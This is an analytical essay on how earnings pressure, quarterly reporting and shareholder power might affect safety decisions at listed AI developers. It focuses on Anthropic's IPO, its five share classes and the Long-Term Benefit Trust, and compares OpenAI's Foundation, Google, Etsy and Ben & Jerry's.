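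Firms that beat the forecast easily had fewer injuries than firms that just met it. If extra orders were raising both profits and injuries, the firms that beat it easily should have had more. Caskey and Ozel also found heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending at the firms that just met their forecasts, which may explain the injuries. The link between just meeting a forecast and injuries was weaker where unions were stronger and where injuries raised a firm's insurance premiums more.

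The comparison probably understates how much damage a cut does, because it includes firms that didn't need to cut anything. Some firms narrowly meet a forecast by luck, and others persuade analysts to lower the forecast beforehand.

Missing an earnings target can be expensive. eBay's shares fell 22% after the company missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

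Analysts can also make companies safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at firms that more analysts followed, especially where the firm's own governance was weak or few workers in the industry belonged to unions. Managers at these firms were also more likely to discuss safety when presenting their results. Analyst coverage and earnings targets can have opposite effects on safety, because being followed by analysts is different from being just short of a target. But analysts can ask about injuries because companies have to record them. AI developers have no comparable count of near-accidents or skipped tests, so their analysts have much less to ask about.

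### Toxic releases near the forecast

American firms that met their profit forecast, or beat it by two cents a share or less, released about 15% more toxic chemicals than would otherwise be expected. Workplace injuries cost the employer money, but most of the harm from a toxic release falls on other people, as it would if someone misused an AI model.

In 2009 the chipmaker Texas Instruments released an extra 6.4 tons of hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas that forms when manufacturers etch silicon. The company had a high rating for its environmental record at the time. Manufacturers remove the gas with equipment that they can switch off and on again. Removal costs an estimated $20.6 million a ton, so not removing the extra 6.4 tons would have saved $132 million, or about 10 cents a share before tax. Savings like these could help a firm reach an earnings target, but they don't prove that anyone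 at Texas Instruments decided to pollute for that reason.

Higher production is a more serious rival explanation here than it was for injuries, because a factory that makes more chips normally releases more gas. Companies also report their own releases, so a careful company can report more gas than a careless one that measures less.

Some AI safety measures resemble that equipment. Monitoring, for example, uses computing power that could serve paying customers. A developer could reduce monitoring for the last three weeks of a quarter to serve more of them, then restore it. Outsiders would probably never know unless something went wrong in those weeks. There is no evidence that a developer has done this.

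### Would less frequent reports help?

If the pressure comes from quarterly results, publishing them less often might relieve it. Suppose Alder has sales of $25 million a quarter and loses $5 million through a safety delay. The loss would equal a fifth of its sales in a quarterly report but a tenth in a half-yearly one. Alder would also face two deadlines a year instead of four.

The best evidence for this idea comes from the years when American companies began reporting more often. The stock market regulator, the SEC, required yearly reports from 1934, half-yearly ones from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam compared firms that moved to more frequent reports between 1950 and 1970 with firms whose schedule did not change. Investment fell substantially at the firms that began reporting more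 often, and the economists concluded that short-termism was the most likely cause. But some firms had moved early by choice and may already have been slowing down.

A more recent test in Britain had a different result. Britain required listed companies to publish quarterly updates from 2007 to 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017) found that introducing the rule had no material effect on investment. Fewer than 10% of companies had stopped publishing the updates by the end of 2015, and those that stopped did not invest noticeably more than the others.

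The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the reporting rules differed. A British company could satisfy its rule with a few paragraphs about its business and no profit figure, so its managers often had no quarterly number to improve. American companies had to publish actual figures. The American study is therefore closer to Anthropic's situation in what companies report, although it mostly concerns factories from seventy years ago and, like the British study, did not measure safety.

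The SEC's current proposal would let each company choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports. It had not been adopted by late November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton discussed it. Most of the more than 200,000 public comments opposed it. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), published by the campaign group Keep It Quarterly, which opposes the plan, cited a tracker at Ohio State University that put the opposition at 99%. The SEC's chairman thought the commenters had misunderstood the proposal, and the campaigners expected the agency to go ahead.

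Even if the SEC adopts the plan, British experience suggests that few companies would change their reporting schedule. A developer that did would give outsiders less information about its finances, and investors might take the change as a sign of bad news.

### How shareholders reacted to AI spending

The share prices of large technology companies show more directly how stock markets react to costly AI plans. These prices sometimes moved sharply the day after the companies announced their spending.

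| Company and date | What it announced | Share price the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, February 2025 | $75bn of investment in 2025 | −7% |
| Microsoft, July 2025 | Over $30bn in the next quarter | +4% |
| Meta, October 2025 | At least $70bn in 2025, with a larger increase to follow | −11% |
| Meta, January 2026 | $115bn to $135bn in 2026 | +10% |
| Microsoft, January 2026 | $37.5bn spent in one quarter | −10% |
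| Alphabet, February 2026 | $175bn to $185bn in 2026 | Little change |

The companies announced their spending alongside their results, so the changes in their share prices reflect shareholders' reactions to both. Meta's shares fell when it hinted at a large spending increase, but rose three months later, in January, when it announced one and predicted strong sales. Alphabet's fall in 2025 came with disappointing cloud sales, and Microsoft's in 2026 came with concern about its dependence on OpenAI.

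Alphabet and Meta did not cut back after their shares fell. Alphabet raised its spending plan for 2025 twice, to at least $91 billion, and then roughly doubled its spending for 2026. Microsoft's shares also fell by about 3% in October 2025 after it reported quarterly investment of $34.9 billion, but it spent more the next quarter. The founders of Alphabet and Meta control most of the votes, but Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so a company apparently doesn't need one to keep spending after a one-day fall in its share price.

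This is encouraging evidence that shareholders are patient with data centers, from which they expect a profit. It is weaker evidence that they would be patient with safety spending, partly because accountants treat the two differently. A company that buys $100 million of servers and expects to use them for five years normally spreads the cost over that period, so profit falls by only $5 million each quarter. If it spends $100 million a year on safety researchers, profit falls by $25 million each quarter. A manager who wanted to raise profit over the next few quarters would gain five times as much by cutting the researchers as by cutting the servers.

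### What analysts expect of Anthropic

Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to be about $52 billion in 2026 and $136 billion in 2027 (Chittum, 2026, *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*). Anthropic took in about $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the forecast implies $18.7 billion in the fourth quarter, only about 10% more than in the third. Revenue would then have to grow by about 25% in every quarter of 2027 to reach $136 billion. Goldman therefore expects growth to speed up again, which probably requires better models as well as more customers.

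Most analysts share this optimism. By November 24, when Anthropic's shares closed at $81.92, Wedbush, Canaccord Genuity and Needham had set price targets of $120, $135 and $150. By December 1, at least a dozen analysts recommended buying, three were neutral and none recommended selling, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). One skeptic, the fund manager Ken Mahoney, pointed to a Financial Times estimate that Anthropic would need more than $600 billion in yearly revenue to earn an adequate return on its infrastructure commitments.

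Anthropic had not reported results as a listed company by early December. InTickers' *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Analysis* found no announced earnings date as of November 22 and used February 20, 2027 as a placeholder, but that is a Saturday, when companies rarely publish results. American rules generally give a newly listed company until the end of March to file its report on the previous calendar year.

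### Which safety costs a target would reach

A late release could do far more damage to a quarter than a safety team does. Take a quarter in 2027 in which analysts expect Anthropic to earn $30 billion of revenue, growing by 25% a quarter. If a delayed model postponed all of that growth by six weeks, revenue would come in about 10%, or $3 billion, below the forecast. The 1,000-person safety team from the earlier example would cost $250 million in the same quarter, less than 1% of revenue. (The first figure is too high for most delays, because existing products would keep gaining customers.)

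Dismissing the whole safety team would save far less than the earnings shortfall. A manager about to miss a target would gain much more by releasing the model early, as would one whose company was running out of cash. The temptation would be strongest if testers found a problem shortly before the release, after analysts had already included the new model in their forecasts. If the company announced a delay months ahead, analysts would have time to lower their forecasts and the company could still meet them, although its share price might already have fallen.

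The safety team is still at some risk, however. Anthropic's valuation at the offer price implies about 18 billion shares, so saving $250 million would add about 1.4 cents a share before tax, enough to turn a one-cent miss into a narrow success. Dismissing staff late in a quarter would save little in that quarter, as would cutting the computing reserved for safety experiments under a fixed contract. But a manager could quickly save money by cancelling outside tests or leaving vacancies unfilled.

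The pressure on safety also depends on whether shareholders judge a company by profit or by revenue. A company can raise its profit by cutting staff, but to raise revenue it has to sell more. Anthropic's investors care mostly about growth, so for now the pressure should be to release models sooner and to accept customers it would otherwise refuse. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, noted that the company's 80% margin leaves out the cost of training models. Safety work that slowed training would not directly reduce that margin, but checks that made each answer more expensive to produce probably would.

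Refusing a customer is less likely to make a company miss its earnings target than a delay that costs the same amount. Once analysts know that Alder turns down surveillance contracts, they leave that income out of their forecasts. The refusal still makes Alder less valuable, but it doesn't make earnings fall short of forecasts every quarter.

### Anthropic's first delay after listing

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. No incident had forced the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. In *We Must Pace the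 Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argued for legal limits on the speed of AI development.

The shares rose $14.57 that day, or 15.9%, to $106.45, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. This added roughly $260 billion to the company's market value. Critics of the listing had warned that the share price would react to decisions that put safety before profit, presumably by falling.

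Investors may have been buying for other reasons. MarketWatch noted that they were also waiting for a cybersecurity announcement from Anthropic. The shares had also been volatile, opening at $111.50 on their first day and later briefly trading at $73.85, before Anthropic had reported any results as a listed company. With swings that large, one day's rise is weak evidence that shareholders like caution, though it shows that a six-week delay need not frighten them.

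The delay should also have little effect on the next few quarterly reports. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted that the models already on sale were unaffected. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects, but its costs barely change because it pays them either way. The move instead slows progress on future models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described a trial rule with the same effect, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a more advanced model before using it to improve later ones.

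Wedbush analyst Ygal Arounian did not expect the delay to affect revenue materially and thought investors had already allowed for short delays because of Anthropic's record, but said longer delays could change this. Shareholders would have more to lose if Anthropic held back a finished model late in a quarter whose forecast already included the model's sales. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September was closer to that situation, but OpenAI was private and had no published forecast to miss.

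## Can charters and founder control protect safety decisions after listing?

Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed training its next model in November 2026, so shareholders had no reason to fight the decision. They might fight a longer delay that lowered the share price. At most listed companies, angry shareholders can threaten to replace the directors, but Anthropic's public shareholders normally can't decide the election for any board seat.

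### Anthropic's five classes of shares

In its prospectus, Anthropic described five kinds of shares that separate owning the company from controlling it:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
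| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together they own roughly 9% of the company. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of Anthropic but still 50.1% of the general votes. Selling more shares to the public does not reduce their share of the votes, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

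The founders can use this power only if most of them agree how to vote. Otherwise, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. In late October the Trust had four: the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That could matter if its directors had to judge a test result that safety experts disagreed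 about.

The Trust's influence comes mainly from choosing four of the seven directors. The trustees do not approve individual models, and the prospectus gives the Trust no authority over daily management or strategy, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described it as able to stop company decisions. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to give the Trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gave the trustees time to act through the directors they had chosen.

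The Trust has a majority on the board only if all four of its seats are filled. In early October, one had been empty since May. That left three Trust directors and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a representative of the investors. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie, so the Trust's directors would have lost a vote in which the two groups opposed each other.

### Who can end the arrangement

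Before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could apparently end the Trust and dismiss the directors it had appointed. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School and Idan Reiter reported this in their paper on "Ben & Jerry's risk". Fried, whom Gioino interviewed for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), approved of this "kill switch" because he expected trustees to avoid extreme decisions if investors could remove them. The same power is a weakness for anyone who wants the Trust to block a dangerous but profitable release.

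The exact terms were hard to check. loops found no such power in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the Trust's agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

The founders' new share makes it harder for outside investors to use any such power. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the change. In any vote that counts the Class F share, public shareholders have at most 49.9%, so they can't reach a majority without the founders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

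The Trust will gain power if enough founders leave, because its share has no expiry date and the founders' share does. Once the Class F share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of them up for election each year. An outside investor would then need several years to replace all the directors the Trust does not choose. If somebody else ever got hold of the Trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

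### A six-month delay

Suppose Anthropic's board holds back a finished model for six months because testers cannot rule out that it would help someone make a biological weapon. The shares fall by 20% from their offer price of $83, which cuts the company's value by $300 billion. An investment firm that owns 3% of Anthropic loses $9 billion and wants the model released.

The firm can sell its shares, which might lower the price further. It can also criticize the board publicly and ask shareholders to vote for a resolution or new directors. A resolution about a release date would normally be only advisory, because Delaware law leaves business decisions to the board.

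In an election, the firm could compete for three of the seven seats. If 70% of the Class A votes supported its candidates but the founders opposed them, the candidates would get only 70% of 49.9%, or about 35% of the total, and lose. If the founders were deadlocked, the Class F votes would split the same way as the Class A votes, so the candidates would get 70% and win all three seats. Even then, the Trust's four directors could continue the delay.

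The founders might want the model released too. They could replace the same three directors but would still be one vote short on a full board. To go further, they would need the employees' help in overruling the Trust. Many employees would be tempted, because on NPR's estimate of their holdings, a 20% fall in the share price would cost them $46 billion, or almost $9 million each on average. The founders would each lose about $4 billion on paper, though they would otherwise have given four-fifths of that to causes they support.

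The trustees could replace any of their directors who wavered under pressure. They could also replace directors who insisted on the delay, if the trustees thought the danger was exaggerated. The structure doesn't require the Trust to take the more cautious side.

At many companies, a fall in the share price after a costly delay would attract bidders, but nobody could buy Anthropic without the approval of its board and, in practice, its founders. This is probably the clearest way its structure protects a decision to delay.

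All this assumes the decision reaches the board. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring management to refer such decisions to the board. If the chief executive released the model without asking, the directors could only react afterwards. Public shareholders who thought the release reckless would have as little power over it as the investment firm that wanted it sooner.

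### What public benefit law requires

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity. The law does not set weights for these interests, so directors decide how much profit to give up for a given reduction in danger.

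Courts give directors wide discretion. Directors meet the balancing duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict. A board that delayed a model after a worrying test would almost certainly meet this standard, and one that released the model after hearing serious arguments on both sides probably would too.

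Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, though someone harmed by a model could still sue on other grounds. At a private company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would have been worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. At a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At the offer price, $2 million is about 24,000 Anthropic shares. The listing therefore made it much easier for shareholders to sue, whether they wanted more profit or more caution.

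Directors of ordinary companies also have broad discretion, and can usually defend a safety delay by arguing that an accident would hurt the company's long-run value. Public benefit status matters more when the danger is to people outside the company and when someone tries to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's high offer just because they distrusted him with a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern, according to the story as carried by ABC News.

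Anthropic must report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its public benefit, but it largely chooses how to measure its success. Other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the software developer Veeva Systems, are far smaller, so they offer little guidance on what a court would do about a decision worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

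A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. By default, the board must propose the change and a majority of the votes must approve it. The founders' 50.1% would be enough to approve it, but at Anthropic the Trust's directors could refuse to propose it.

### OpenAI's Foundation

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has more formal power over OpenAI than the Trust has over Anthropic. Since the October 2025 restructuring, it has been able to appoint and remove every director of the business. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general also required the directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, must balance profit against other interests.

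In practice, an internal group at OpenAI assesses a new model and recommends safeguards, then chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. If the committee disagreed, it would have to overrule that decision. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September did not test the committee's independence, because OpenAI's management publicly supported it.

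Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the two boards can hardly supervise each other. Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

Fried thinks the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. Fried objects both that they could badly hurt investors and that Altman chose the current board. Both concerns could be justified at different times, since directors who now defer to management may be replaced by bolder ones.

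The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI. A 26% stake would be worth $325 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation in OpenAI's unfinished funding round, before any dilution. If a delayed model lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $32 billion that it could have spent on charity. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, have no stake in the company.

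A listing would make OpenAI disclose more, which would help outsiders see whether the committee ever overrules management. But the Foundation's powers might come under pressure before the listing. Fried said that if the structure made it difficult to list at a reasonable valuation, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. OpenAI would have a stronger case if it were short of money, and officials might be reluctant to endanger a company with so many employees and suppliers. Anthropic's listing weakens that case, since investors paid a record sum for shares even though they could not control the board.

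### Musk's votes at SpaceX

Webull reported that Elon Musk has significant voting power at SpaceX through its two classes of shares. This could protect xAI from shareholders who want a faster release, but it doesn't require him to slow one down.

xAI had once made a formal commitment to the public. It registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's, but had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC reported the following year. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its original mission. xAI was still private and its founder was in charge, so stock market pressure cannot explain the change. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for safety, while SpaceX was already listed.

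The contrast with Anthropic shows that founders with similar voting power can have very different priorities. An investor or regulator who knew only the founders' voting power could not have predicted which company would get the better safety grade.

### Companies with unequal votes

Founders have become much better at keeping control when their companies list. Lichtenberg cited figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* gave the usual defense that such shares protect founders from shareholder pressure.

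Some evidence supports this defense. In *Growth Opportunities, Short-Term Market Pressure, and Dual-Class Share Structure* (2016), Jordan, Kim and Liu found that companies with unequal voting rights faced less short-term pressure than similar companies with equal voting rights. For example, they had fewer short-term shareholders. In *Dual-Class Share Structure and Innovation* (2023), Baran, Forst and Via found that companies with greater insider control tended to be more inventive, although the benefit faded in the years after listing.

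Ritter found that shares in technology companies with unequal voting rights beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those in technology companies with one class of shares trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal voting rights may not have caused the difference, because founders of the most promising companies can demand the most control.

The advantage does not seem to last. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that companies with unequal votes tended to be worth more than similar companies when they listed, but lost this premium within about a decade. Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that seven or more years after listing, companies whose founders could keep their extra votes forever sold at a substantial discount to companies whose founders'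 extra votes would eventually expire. The Class F share can expire, but only when founders leave, so it might last for decades.

A lower share price need not mean less safety, since shareholders would also value a company at less if its founder spent heavily to protect the public. But *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) found other reasons for lower valuations. The more insiders' votes exceeded their ownership, the more chief executives earned and the more often their companies made acquisitions that lost shareholders money. Michael Jensen predicted similar behaviour from managers with spare cash. None of these studies measured accidents or harm to the public, so they show that founders use their freedom, but not whether they use it for safety.

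### Google's promise and Etsy's

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, made a similar case for control in a 2004 letter to future shareholders. They promised to do good things for the world "even if we forgo some short term gains", and said they would not give traditional earnings forecasts. Their shares carried ten votes each. The letter helped make "Don't be evil" famous, but the motto was not legally binding.

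Founder control can stop shareholders from forcing a company to break its promises, but it did not stop Google from dropping one under competitive pressure. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025, citing global competition over AI. Page and Brin still had more than half of the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet, so public shareholders could not have forced the change, though both they and the founders may have wanted it.

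Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, had strong public commitments but no special shares to defend them. When it listed in 2015, it held a certificate for good social and environmental practice from the nonprofit B Lab. Two years later its shares were below their offer price, and an investor with about 2% of the company publicly demanded changes. Etsy replaced its chief executive and cut more than a fifth of its staff. It also gave up the certificate, which it could have kept only by becoming a public benefit corporation.

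Etsy's shares more than quadrupled over the next two years. A founder with enough votes could have refused the changes, but might also have protected a lot of waste. For AI safety, the worry is that an investor needed only a small stake to start the process. A 2% stake in Anthropic would cost $30 billion at the offer price, and its holder would still face the founders' votes.

### Ben & Jerry's independent board

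When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. Board members chose their own successors, and Unilever could not easily remove them. For two decades any disagreements stayed mostly private.

In 2021 the board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected. Some American states sold almost $1 billion of their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. The dispute was not the only cause, since investors also disliked Unilever's attempt to buy a large consumer health business in January 2022. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, against the board's wishes. It later separated its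 ice cream business from the rest of the company.

Fried and Reiter think the board provoked the owners into defeating its purpose by using its power against their wishes, a mistake that Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's Foundation could repeat. They interpret OpenAI's crisis the same way, because the directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and Altman stayed. Fried counts only three companies that have ever given such guardians power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not copy the arrangement when they left OpenAI and started their own companies.

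Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic's case differs from that of Ben & Jerry's. Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's and wanted to overrule its board, while Anthropic's founders created the Trust, helped select its first trustees, and have more votes than all public shareholders together. A conflict with investors would therefore be less dangerous to the Trust than a conflict with the founders. The Ben & Jerry's board went about twenty years without an open confrontation. If the most dangerous period for AI is shorter than that, even an arrangement that eventually fails could be useful.

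Guardians can also influence decisions without winning a public fight. A chief executive who expects the board to object may run another test before asking for approval. Outsiders would not see this effect but would hear about confrontations that went badly, so the known cases probably make guardians look less effective than they are. But a board that fears the fate of OpenAI's 2023 directors may not object at all.

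### Employees who can sell and leave

Neither the Trust nor the founders can make employees stay. During the six-month delay, Anthropic could protect the value of new pay fairly cheaply. It gave employees about $1.1 billion of shares in the third quarter of 2026, or $4.4 billion at a yearly rate. If the share price fell 20%, it would have to issue 25% more shares to pay the same amount, which would dilute other shareholders by less than an additional 0.1% a year.

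The $46 billion loss on shares that employees already held would be much harder to make up. Some employees might leave for a rival whose shares were rising and which could offer to replace part of what they had lost. The founders might then release the model early to keep the people who built it, much as OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 when employees threatened to resign.

Anthropic's employees could also defend the delay. Many joined because they were worried about AI, and those who had already sold enough shares to be rich could afford to lose money on the rest. If the founders tried to overrule the Trust, employees could withhold their Class E votes or threaten to resign. This protection would weaken if Anthropic grew mainly by hiring people attracted by the value of its shares.
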